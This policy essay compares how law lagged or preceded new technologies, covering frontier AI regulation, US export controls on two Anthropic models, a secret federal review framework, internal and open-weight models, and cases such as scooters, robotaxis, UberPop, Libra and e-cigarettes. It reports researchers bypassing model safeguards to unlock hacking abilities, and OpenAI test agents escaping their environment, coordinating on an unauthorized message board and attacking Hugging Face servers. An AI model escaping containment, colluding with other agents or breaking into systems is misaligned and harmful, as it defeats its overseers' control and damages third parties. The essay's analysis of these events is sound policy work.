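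The department also argued that compulsory licensing would leave only the largest technology companies able to afford training. That is a reasonable concern, but free copying has already given those companies an advantage. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic built their early models before anyone expected them to pay for most of the text, and used them to attract customers and investors. Those models are now obsolete, but the companies still benefit from the money and users they brought in. A rule requiring payment only for future training would charge new competitors for material that the established companies used for free when they started.

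## Releasing frontier AI models ahead of the law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers may have broken copyright or privacy law in training these models, but they did not need permission to release them in the United States or Europe. Ride-hailing drivers lacked a license that taxi drivers had to buy, but OpenAI had no license to apply for when it put ChatGPT online in November 2022, because nobody had ever needed one to publish a language model. Biber and colleagues distinguish gaps in the law from end-runs around it, and this was more a gap than an end-run.

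The US government sought information about frontier models through two arrangements, neither of which required developers to get a permit before release. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

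AI use has grown quickly to more than a billion people, and two of the leading developers are reportedly preparing stock market listings that could be among the largest in history. Frontier AI therefore resembles ride-hailing more in how it grew than in how it entered the market. The law in both Europe and the United States still lags behind the technology.

### Europe's transition periods

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Those rules took effect on August 2, 2025. Models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. This is a form of grandfathering, in which a new law exempts products already in use or gives them longer to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect, so it does not get the extra time.

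The two extra years to comply help developers little, because they replace their models so often that few of the older ones will still be on sale in August 2027. A transition period is much more useful to companies whose products stay on sale for many years.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment that took effect six days earlier, on July 27. It postponed the rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning "nudification" apps.

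Under another transition rule, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 can therefore avoid the duties as long as it does not change the design significantly. The postponement gave companies another 16 months to put exempt systems on the market.

Companies had lobbied for the delay, and it looks like lawmakers gave way to an established industry. The Commission also had a practical reason for it. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late, and enforcing the duties without them would have left companies to guess how to comply.

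### Congress and the state laws

In the United States, AI companies have sought federal legislation to override state AI laws, much as ride-hailing companies got state legislatures to override local rules. They have not yet succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican leaders were looking for another way to block enforcement of those laws.

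President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to create a "minimally burdensome" national framework and supersede state laws the administration considered restrictive, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that Trump's next major AI order, in June 2026, did not mention pre-empting state laws.

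Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

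Congress had passed no such law by early December. A law limited to three years would be less drastic than the ride-hailing statutes, which overrode cities indefinitely. But three years is a long time in AI, and in that time the main American rules for frontier developers, in California and New York, might have no effect.

### The withdrawal of two models

The clearest counterexample to the usual pattern came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans on short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*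 (2026), a nonprofit's lawsuit seeking government records, puts the time from order to shutdown at ninety minutes.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company alerted senior officials after researchers apparently found a way around the models' safeguards. This reportedly let the researchers use the models' hacking abilities without restriction, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

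The department relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown, a law firm, explains why both uses were new:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export.
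- The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner.

A bill pending in Congress would have given Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority. The government was therefore interpreting an old statute aggressively, much as Uber had in 2010. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Members of Congress also questioned the action in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

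On June 26 the department exempted a list of "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to the models the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserving the right to bring back the license requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

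A popular AI service was evidently not too big to ban, at least briefly and on national security grounds. The ban cut off all users within ninety minutes, which no American city ever did to Uber. But the ban lasted less than three weeks, and dependence on the models helps explain the order in which users got them back. Defenders wanted Mythos for the same abilities that made it dangerous, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

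### A licensing system without a licensing law

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set out a voluntary process for new models:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
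2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The relevant section of the order states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

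OpenAI's next release tested how voluntary the process was. On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

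*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His earlier, more detailed piece for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Critics on the right agree. Adam Thierer of R Street told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and the Foundation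 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

A voluntary process can work like a license. Suppose that cooperating means waiting 30 days, which costs a developer $60 million but removes the risk of a forced withdrawal that would cost it $300 million. The developer should wait if it thinks the chance of a withdrawal is otherwise above one in five. Before June 2026, a developer could reasonably have put that chance near zero. After one withdrawal, its lawyers would have to take the possibility seriously, even if they thought the government would eventually lose in court.

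Unlike a normal licensing system, this one does not publish its rules. The administration finished the framework in early August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they had to work largely from memory. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. One source summarized the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

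The government has not disclosed:

- the framework's text or its legal basis;
- which companies take part;
- how officials select trusted partners, and whether foreign governments can be among them.

Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 to get these details. It did not ask for the NSA's classified tests, and officials have acknowledged that the framework is not classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Meanwhile, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo.

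Some secrecy may be justified, since a published list of the hacking abilities that worry the NSA could help attackers. But this risk doesn't explain why the names of participants and the rules for choosing partners are also withheld. A hospital that wants early access to a model so it can check its software cannot find out how to qualify. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared a system that favored government-approved closed models from a few large firms.

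In this case the government itself acted ahead of the law. In June 2026 it began using a system of control without a statute. Developers are adjusting to the system, and Congress may eventually write it into law. Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Granting that power would legalize part of the existing practice.

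### Users who do not act like Uber's riders

Uber's riders helped protect it from bans. AI companies have far more users, but those users have not given them similar political support. In AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) draws that conclusion from a comparison of five surveys.

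People can use a product every day and still want its makers to slow down. Banning Uber would have taken away a service riders already had, but delaying the next AI model leaves users with the chatbot they have now, so they lose nothing they would notice. They can also switch to a competitor if one company's model disappears. Users have more reason to object when a government withdraws a model they already rely on, as the customer that sued over Fable 5 did.

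The industry also did badly in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI companies' campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring stricter safety rules had done well, but found that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The result is therefore weak evidence that voters punished the industry's candidates for their views on AI, especially given the large swing to one party. It may still matter to legislators, who now have less reason to think they will lose their seats if they oppose the industry. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely, although a bill would still need Trump's signature.

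Governments may be the AI companies' most useful supporters. Federal agencies want advanced AI for defense and intelligence, whereas city officials did not need Uber for their own work. Executive Order 14409 also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. In this respect AI resembles police facial recognition, which the state both bought and regulated.

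A government customer can also punish a supplier. After Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Conner cites the dispute as a reason to distrust the export controls that followed, but allows that another administration might legitimately have imposed them. Mayer Brown notes that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for its security concerns. Retaliation and security may both have been motives, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell how much each counted.

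### Legal consequences of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

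On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR published its own findings. No American law required either document. Axios reported in September that Congress had never defined an AI incident or said who should investigate one, and that existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. California's law, for example, treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

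The final version of the administration's framework, which officials showed to companies in early August, had no process for publicly reporting incidents. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's own report is due in early 2027.

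Enforcement agencies used existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, and its case against Facebook suggests that any large fine could be years away.

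California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit will test whether a state can hold a developer responsible for what its agents did in an internal test.

Legislators have moved more slowly. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found more of them willing to regulate AI development, but did not expect a quick result. Members of Congress have introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner describes as early attempts. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organization, argues that companies' voluntary reports have not been enough. Before the next major incident, Arnold wants mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and a clearer view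 of how companies use their models internally.

### Models that never leave the company

The Hugging Face agents did their damage without OpenAI releasing anything to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organization that developed it. The developer may use such a system to write code, analyze customers' behavior or help design the next model.

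An internal model can be riskier than the public version. Companies sometimes train "helpful-only" models to comply with any request and use them internally. Companies may also let an internal model read their private code, change their experimental software or start training other models on their servers, none of which a customer's chatbot could do.

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, enacted or proposed in 2025, treat internal use.

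| Rules | Internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Regulators get detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Covered, with confidential risk summaries every quarter | "Extensive" internal use has no definition, and nobody checks the summaries independently |
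| New York's RAISE Act | Covered in nearly the same way, and developers must register | Registration does not reveal which internal models a developer has |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill | Developers must hand over material on request | The ban on noncompliant deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer |

The two state laws go furthest, but their deadlines suit products better than internal systems. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more than when it was assessed. If the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose any of them before its next quarterly summary, and that summary won't include the underlying test results.

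Regulators also need to know how powerful a model is to decide whether the law covers it, but they often can't demand that information until they have shown that the law applies. Users and outside researchers soon find out what a released model can do, but they can't test one that a company keeps internal. Incident reports and whistleblowers help, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither shows regulators a company's normal operations.

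The federal review has the same weakness, because its 30 days come just before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible, so the government may see a model only after the developer has used it for months. The framework would limit employees' access during the review itself. Theo Bearman of IAPS, an AI policy institute, urged the NSA to consider models that their developers never intend to release.

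Stricter control of releases could also make internal use more attractive, since a company that cannot sell its best model can still use it to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

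### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the model's parameters, run the model on their own computers, and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 in ninety minutes because every user reached it through servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped new downloads from the company but left every existing copy running.

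Publishing a model's weights creates a fait accompli on the first day, even without many users or a political campaign. Ordinary lock-in makes a technology hard to remove, but with open weights a regulator may not even be able to find everyone who has a copy.

Under the American framework, nothing should be read as restricting open models after release, according to Axios. Officials told industry executives in August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. For now, the government exempts open models from the review it applies to closed ones, even though it could reverse only a closed model's release.

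One reason for the exemption is that open models let startups and researchers work without depending on a large company or on a service that the government might switch off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Another reason is that a licensing rule might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

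Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

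The officials who warned of lock-in want restrictions now, so they had a reason to stress how hard replacing a model would be. A company can often replace the model in a simple chatbot fairly quickly. Replacement is harder when the company has retrained the model on its own data and built products around it. Governments can't recall a model's weights after a release, but the chairs' recommendations show that they can still control who uses the weights in government work and require a license to deal with the developer.

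The five outcomes used for the earlier cases give mixed results for AI, partly because several of the laws have barely begun to apply.

| Jurisdiction and practice | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States: releasing closed frontier models | Accepted on conditions, most of them unpublished and without a statute |
| United States: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Refused in June, accepted on conditions from July |
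| United States: publishing open weights | Accepted as it stood |
| California: internal use by large developers | Accepted on conditions |
| European Union: general-purpose models | Accepted on conditions, with extra time for older models |
| European Union: high-risk systems | Accepted on conditions that do not yet apply |

### How much time lawmakers have

People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether late regulation is dangerous. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) expects AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but argues that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still has to test it, train its doctors and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On this view, lawmakers have time to learn from early use, and they should use that time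 to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

The opposing view is that lawmakers who wait will run into Collingridge's dilemma and find AI too entrenched to control. Kwon and Casper add that a developer's internal choices shape which models the public gets and how soon. If AI takes over much of AI research, the period when AI is easy to control could end before a legislature finishes its hearings. Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume it leads to superintelligence.

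How much harm a late law allows depends largely on whether the harm requires wide adoption. Job losses generally do, because employers have to reorganize work before they can do without people. That gives lawmakers some extra time, so the EU's postponement of its rules on hiring software may do limited damage. But no institution had to adopt anything before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and none has to before a criminal misuses a downloaded model or a developer loses control of an internal one. In those cases, the harm may be done before a law that is two years late takes effect.

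A company that fixes a flaw in its software is safer from every model that might exploit it, including those with open weights. The June order created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry share newly discovered flaws and coordinate repairs. According to Protect Democracy, the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information. Congress let that protection lapse for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, then renewed it twice, each time temporarily. When the clearinghouse opened in July 2026, a senior official warned that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal.

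## Controls that apply before launch

A regulator who acts before a product has users does not have to take it away from anyone. In ride-hailing, for example, there are not yet any riders to complain to the mayor or drivers to lose income. Authorities have four main tools for acting this early, while control is still easy in Collingridge's sense.

| Tool | How it works | What the authority needs beforehand |
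|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Nobody may sell or use the product until an authority clears it | A law that already covers the product, and enough reviewers to decide on time |
| Staged permits | A few operators start small and grow only if they perform well | Control over the street or market, data from the operators, and the power to revoke permits |
| Moratorium | Nobody may start until officials finish a study or write rules | Authority over the activity, and a condition for ending the pause |
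| Prompt enforcement | The authority applies an existing licensing law from the first day | A law that clearly covers the service, inspectors, and a penalty that the company cannot treat as a running cost |

All four change the earlier comparison, in which launching was worth $45 million and asking was worth about $29 million. If the city removes the service at once, the company earns nothing in the meantime and its chance of legal acceptance stays at 30%. Launching is then worth $20 million (0.3 × 100 − 10), so the company should ask.

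### San Francisco's scooters

In the spring of 2018, Bird, Lime and Spin put thousands of rental electric scooters on San Francisco's streets without permission (Mission Local, 2018). Customers unlocked a scooter with an app and left it wherever their trip ended. The city received thousands of complaints and impounded more than 500 scooters that blocked sidewalks or were parked in the wrong place, according to *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, by the city's transportation director (Reiskin, 2018).

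On April 24, 2018, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors unanimously passed a law requiring a permit to park shared scooters in public places. The companies had to remove their scooters by June 4 and apply for permits by June 7, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018). They therefore could not keep adding riders during the three months or so that officials spent reading the applications.

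Twelve companies applied. The city could have issued five permits but gave only two, to Scoot, which already rented electric mopeds there, and Skip, which had run scooters with a permit in Washington, D.C. It turned down Bird, Lime, Spin, Uber and Lyft, as Engadget's *Bird, Lime, Uber and Lyft strike out on SF scooter permits* (2018) reported. Scoot and Skip could each operate 625 scooters for six months. After that the city could raise the total to 2,500 if the results were good, and it could revoke either permit for documented violations.

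The city also considered whether applicants and their users had obeyed local rules in the past. Streetsblog SF's *SFMTA Issues Permits for Two Scooter Companies* (2018) reports that some applicants complained the city had marked them down for the behavior of parent companies such as Uber and Lyft. That may have been hard on a scooter subsidiary with its own managers. But if a city counts an unauthorized launch against a company, launching early lowers the company's chance of approval.

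Santa Monica, in southern California, made the opposite choice the same week and gave permits to both Bird and Lime. Bird had launched there in 2017 without asking and had paid more than $300,000 to settle a criminal complaint. The city's initial assessment rated Bird 10th of 12 applicants. Bloomberg's *Prominent Scooter Startups Locked Out of San Francisco* (2018) reported that the city's planning director nevertheless counted Bird's and Lime's existing operations in their favor, because keeping them would avoid a gap in service. He also worried about giving the only permits to Uber and Lyft. Santa Monica had left the scooters on the street while it decided, so refusing Bird would have taken away a service people were using.

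San Francisco kept the early launchers out for only about a year. Lime planned to appeal, according to KQED, and asked a court to stop the program, but a judge refused in October 2018. Bird acquired Scoot's place in the city by buying the company in June 2019. In September 2019 the city chose Lime, Spin, Scoot and Uber's Jump for the next round of permits. Skip, which had waited for permission in 2018, lost its place.

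The permits let San Francisco control the number of scooters and set the conditions for operating them. They did little to punish companies for launching early, since a company with enough money could wait a year or buy a competitor that had a permit.

### Robotaxis and the suspension of Cruise

California also uses staged permits for robotaxis (self-driving taxis). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, then commercial use. A company also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares.

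In December 2016 Uber tried to skip the first stage by carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars without a testing permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because a person had to sit behind the wheel. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars, and Uber took them off the road. Uber could have paid fines and kept driving, as it had with ride-hailing, but it could not lawfully drive an unregistered car. It moved the cars to Arizona, where California's permit rule did not apply. In March 2018 one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian there, Elaine Herzberg.

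Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, followed the stages. In June 2022 it got permission to charge for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco, with up to 30 cars. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour, although city officials had objected that the cars got in the way of firefighters. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

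On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said the video Cruise first showed them ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide that week. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

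Staged permits did not prevent the injury, and the commission had expanded the service only two months before the crash. But the permits let the state stop Cruise 22 days after the crash without passing a law or winning a lawsuit. Riders also had little reason to oppose this, since Waymo was still running. However, the system relied on Cruise for information about the crash, and officials said that part of it had failed.

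### Why Dutch taxi law held

Uber launched UberPop in Amsterdam in July 2014. The service let people without a taxi license carry passengers in their own cars, as UberX did in the United States. Uber spent more than a year trying to get the law changed and withdrew the service in November 2015. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019) traces the dispute through 322 newspaper articles and interviews with officials, taxi representatives, journalists and experts. Uber did not take part in an interview.

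Uber campaigned much as it had in the United States. It called itself a technology company, lobbied members of parliament and collected more than 16,000 signatures on a petition. It also sent the responsible ministry a template taken from American ride-hailing law.

The Dutch government had several advantages over American cities:

- Its taxi law was clear and fairly recent. A 2000 reform had opened the market to anyone who passed an exam, had no criminal record and used a properly equipped car. Uber therefore could not blame a fixed number of licenses for keeping drivers out. The authorities called UberPop illegal from the first day, and a court agreed in December 2014.
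- Uber paid its drivers' fines, but it could not protect them from a criminal record. Officials also raided its Amsterdam headquarters in March 2015.
- One national ministry both made taxi policy and enforced it. Uber had no higher government to turn to, as it did in Texas after losing in Austin.
- The market was small. Contracts, such as those for transporting patients, accounted for about 80% of taxi revenue of roughly €1 billion a year, so fewer people would have missed UberPop.

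The government loosened the law in May 2015, dropping the requirements for taximeters and printed receipts. It still required a blue license plate and an on-board computer that recorded trips and working hours, neither of which ordinary private cars had. Uber then launched a Dutch version of UberX with licensed drivers.

Some of the reasons for keeping the computer had little to do with passengers. The government had spent heavily on subsidies for it and wanted to avoid another embarrassing technology failure. Licensed drivers realized that the computer protected them by keeping competitors out. Pelzer and colleagues call this technological lock-in.

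Pelzer and colleagues suggest that Uber might have done better by suspending UberPop after losing in court, because the ministry refused to treat the company as a partner in writing new rules while it was breaking the existing ones. This is plausible but hard to test. If Uber had suspended the service, it would also have lost the satisfied riders its campaign relied on.

The European Union's Court of Justice later ruled out another possible way to avoid national taxi laws. Taxi drivers in Barcelona had sued Uber, which argued that it provided an "information society service", a category that EU law shields from many national licensing rules. On December 20, 2017, the court ruled that UberPop was a transport service because its nonprofessional drivers depended on the app to find passengers and Uber had a decisive influence over their work, including the maximum fare. Each country could therefore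 require licenses.

California had rejected much the same argument in 2013 but legalized the service anyway, whereas the European court left existing national laws in place. The court reached a different result for Airbnb in 2019, holding that it was an information service, partly because its hosts set their own prices and could find guests without it.

### Libra, stopped before it started

In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that people would be able to send through its apps. A reserve of bank deposits and government debt in several currencies would back it, and a Geneva-based association of 28 companies and nonprofits would run it from 2020. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra might have become a major means of payment within months. Withdrawing it after that could have left people unable to reach their money.

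Facebook announced its Libra currency about a year before the planned launch, and it needed partners that were already regulated. In October 2019, two U.S. senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe in a letter that participating in Libra would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three left the Libra Association three days later. Mark Zuckerberg then told Congress that Facebook would not take part in a launch anywhere until American regulators approved.

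The association replaced the basket of currencies with coins tied to single currencies, renamed the project Diem and moved it from Switzerland to the United States. In January 2022 it sold the technology to Silvergate, a California bank, for cash and shares worth about $180 million. Diem's chief executive said it had become clear from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead.

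Regulators refused Facebook's plan, but no agency formally rejected an application, so no court could review the decision. The senators' letter is also a troubling precedent, because they threatened scrutiny of lawful businesses to stop a project that Congress had not banned. Congress did not pass a law on stablecoins until July 2025. The law lets approved companies issue them but makes approval especially difficult for large public companies outside finance, such as Facebook's parent, Meta.

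### New York's pause on fracking

A moratorium works best when nobody has started using the technology. In July 2008 New York's governor ordered an environmental review of large-scale fracking, which releases natural gas by forcing fluid into rock at high pressure, and the state issued no permits for it during the review. Neighboring Pennsylvania allowed companies to drill thousands of wells into the same rock formation.

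New York ended its review in December 2014 by deciding to prohibit high-volume hydraulic fracturing, and the legislature made the ban permanent in 2020. Landowners who had hoped to lease their land objected, but there were no large-scale wells to close or workers to lay off, as there would have been in Pennsylvania. New York may also have had stronger opposition from the start, so the pause during the review may not fully explain the ban.

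The six-year review also shows why businesses distrust moratoria. A state can keep refusing permits without having to defend a ban, unless the law sets a date or condition for ending the pause.

### How premarket approval failed for e-cigarettes

U.S. officials were late to apply an existing approval law to e-cigarettes, which heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine. Since 2009 a company has needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA must decide whether the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", weighing the chance that smokers will switch to it against the chance that young people will take up nicotine.

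The FDA first tried to block e-cigarettes as unapproved drugs, but it lost in court in 2010. It did not extend the tobacco rules to them until 2016. Products already on sale could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, and the deadline was eventually postponed to September 9, 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*. By 2019, more than a quarter of American high school students were using e-cigarettes.

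According to *Tobacco Products*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the FDA then received over 25 million applications for tobacco products in 2020 and 2021, compared with just over a thousand in the two years before. One company applied for about 4.5 million products. The FDA turned most applications away fairly quickly, often because they lacked basic information, but almost 132,000 were still pending at the end of 2025. Between 2018 and 2025, a review took 507 days on average, though the statute allows 180.

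By December 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products. More than 6,000 were on sale in June 2024, most of them illegally, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026). The Tax Foundation, a think tank that wants more authorizations, cites an estimate that unauthorized products made up 69.4% of all e-cigarette sales and 97.6% of disposable e-cigarette sales.

Enforcement was small compared with the illegal market. The Justice Department took 88 actions in four fiscal years, and 50 only added a seller to a list of noncompliant businesses. In October 2024 officials seized three million e-cigarettes worth about $76 million, roughly 1% of an illegal market that was worth $8 billion that year by one estimate.

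Years of FDA tolerance did not give e-cigarette companies a legal right to keep selling, so those that grew during that time risked being stopped later. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the FDA in a dispute over its refusal to authorize flavored products. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

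In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavored products amounted to a rule, which the agency should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* that the ruling overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million products.

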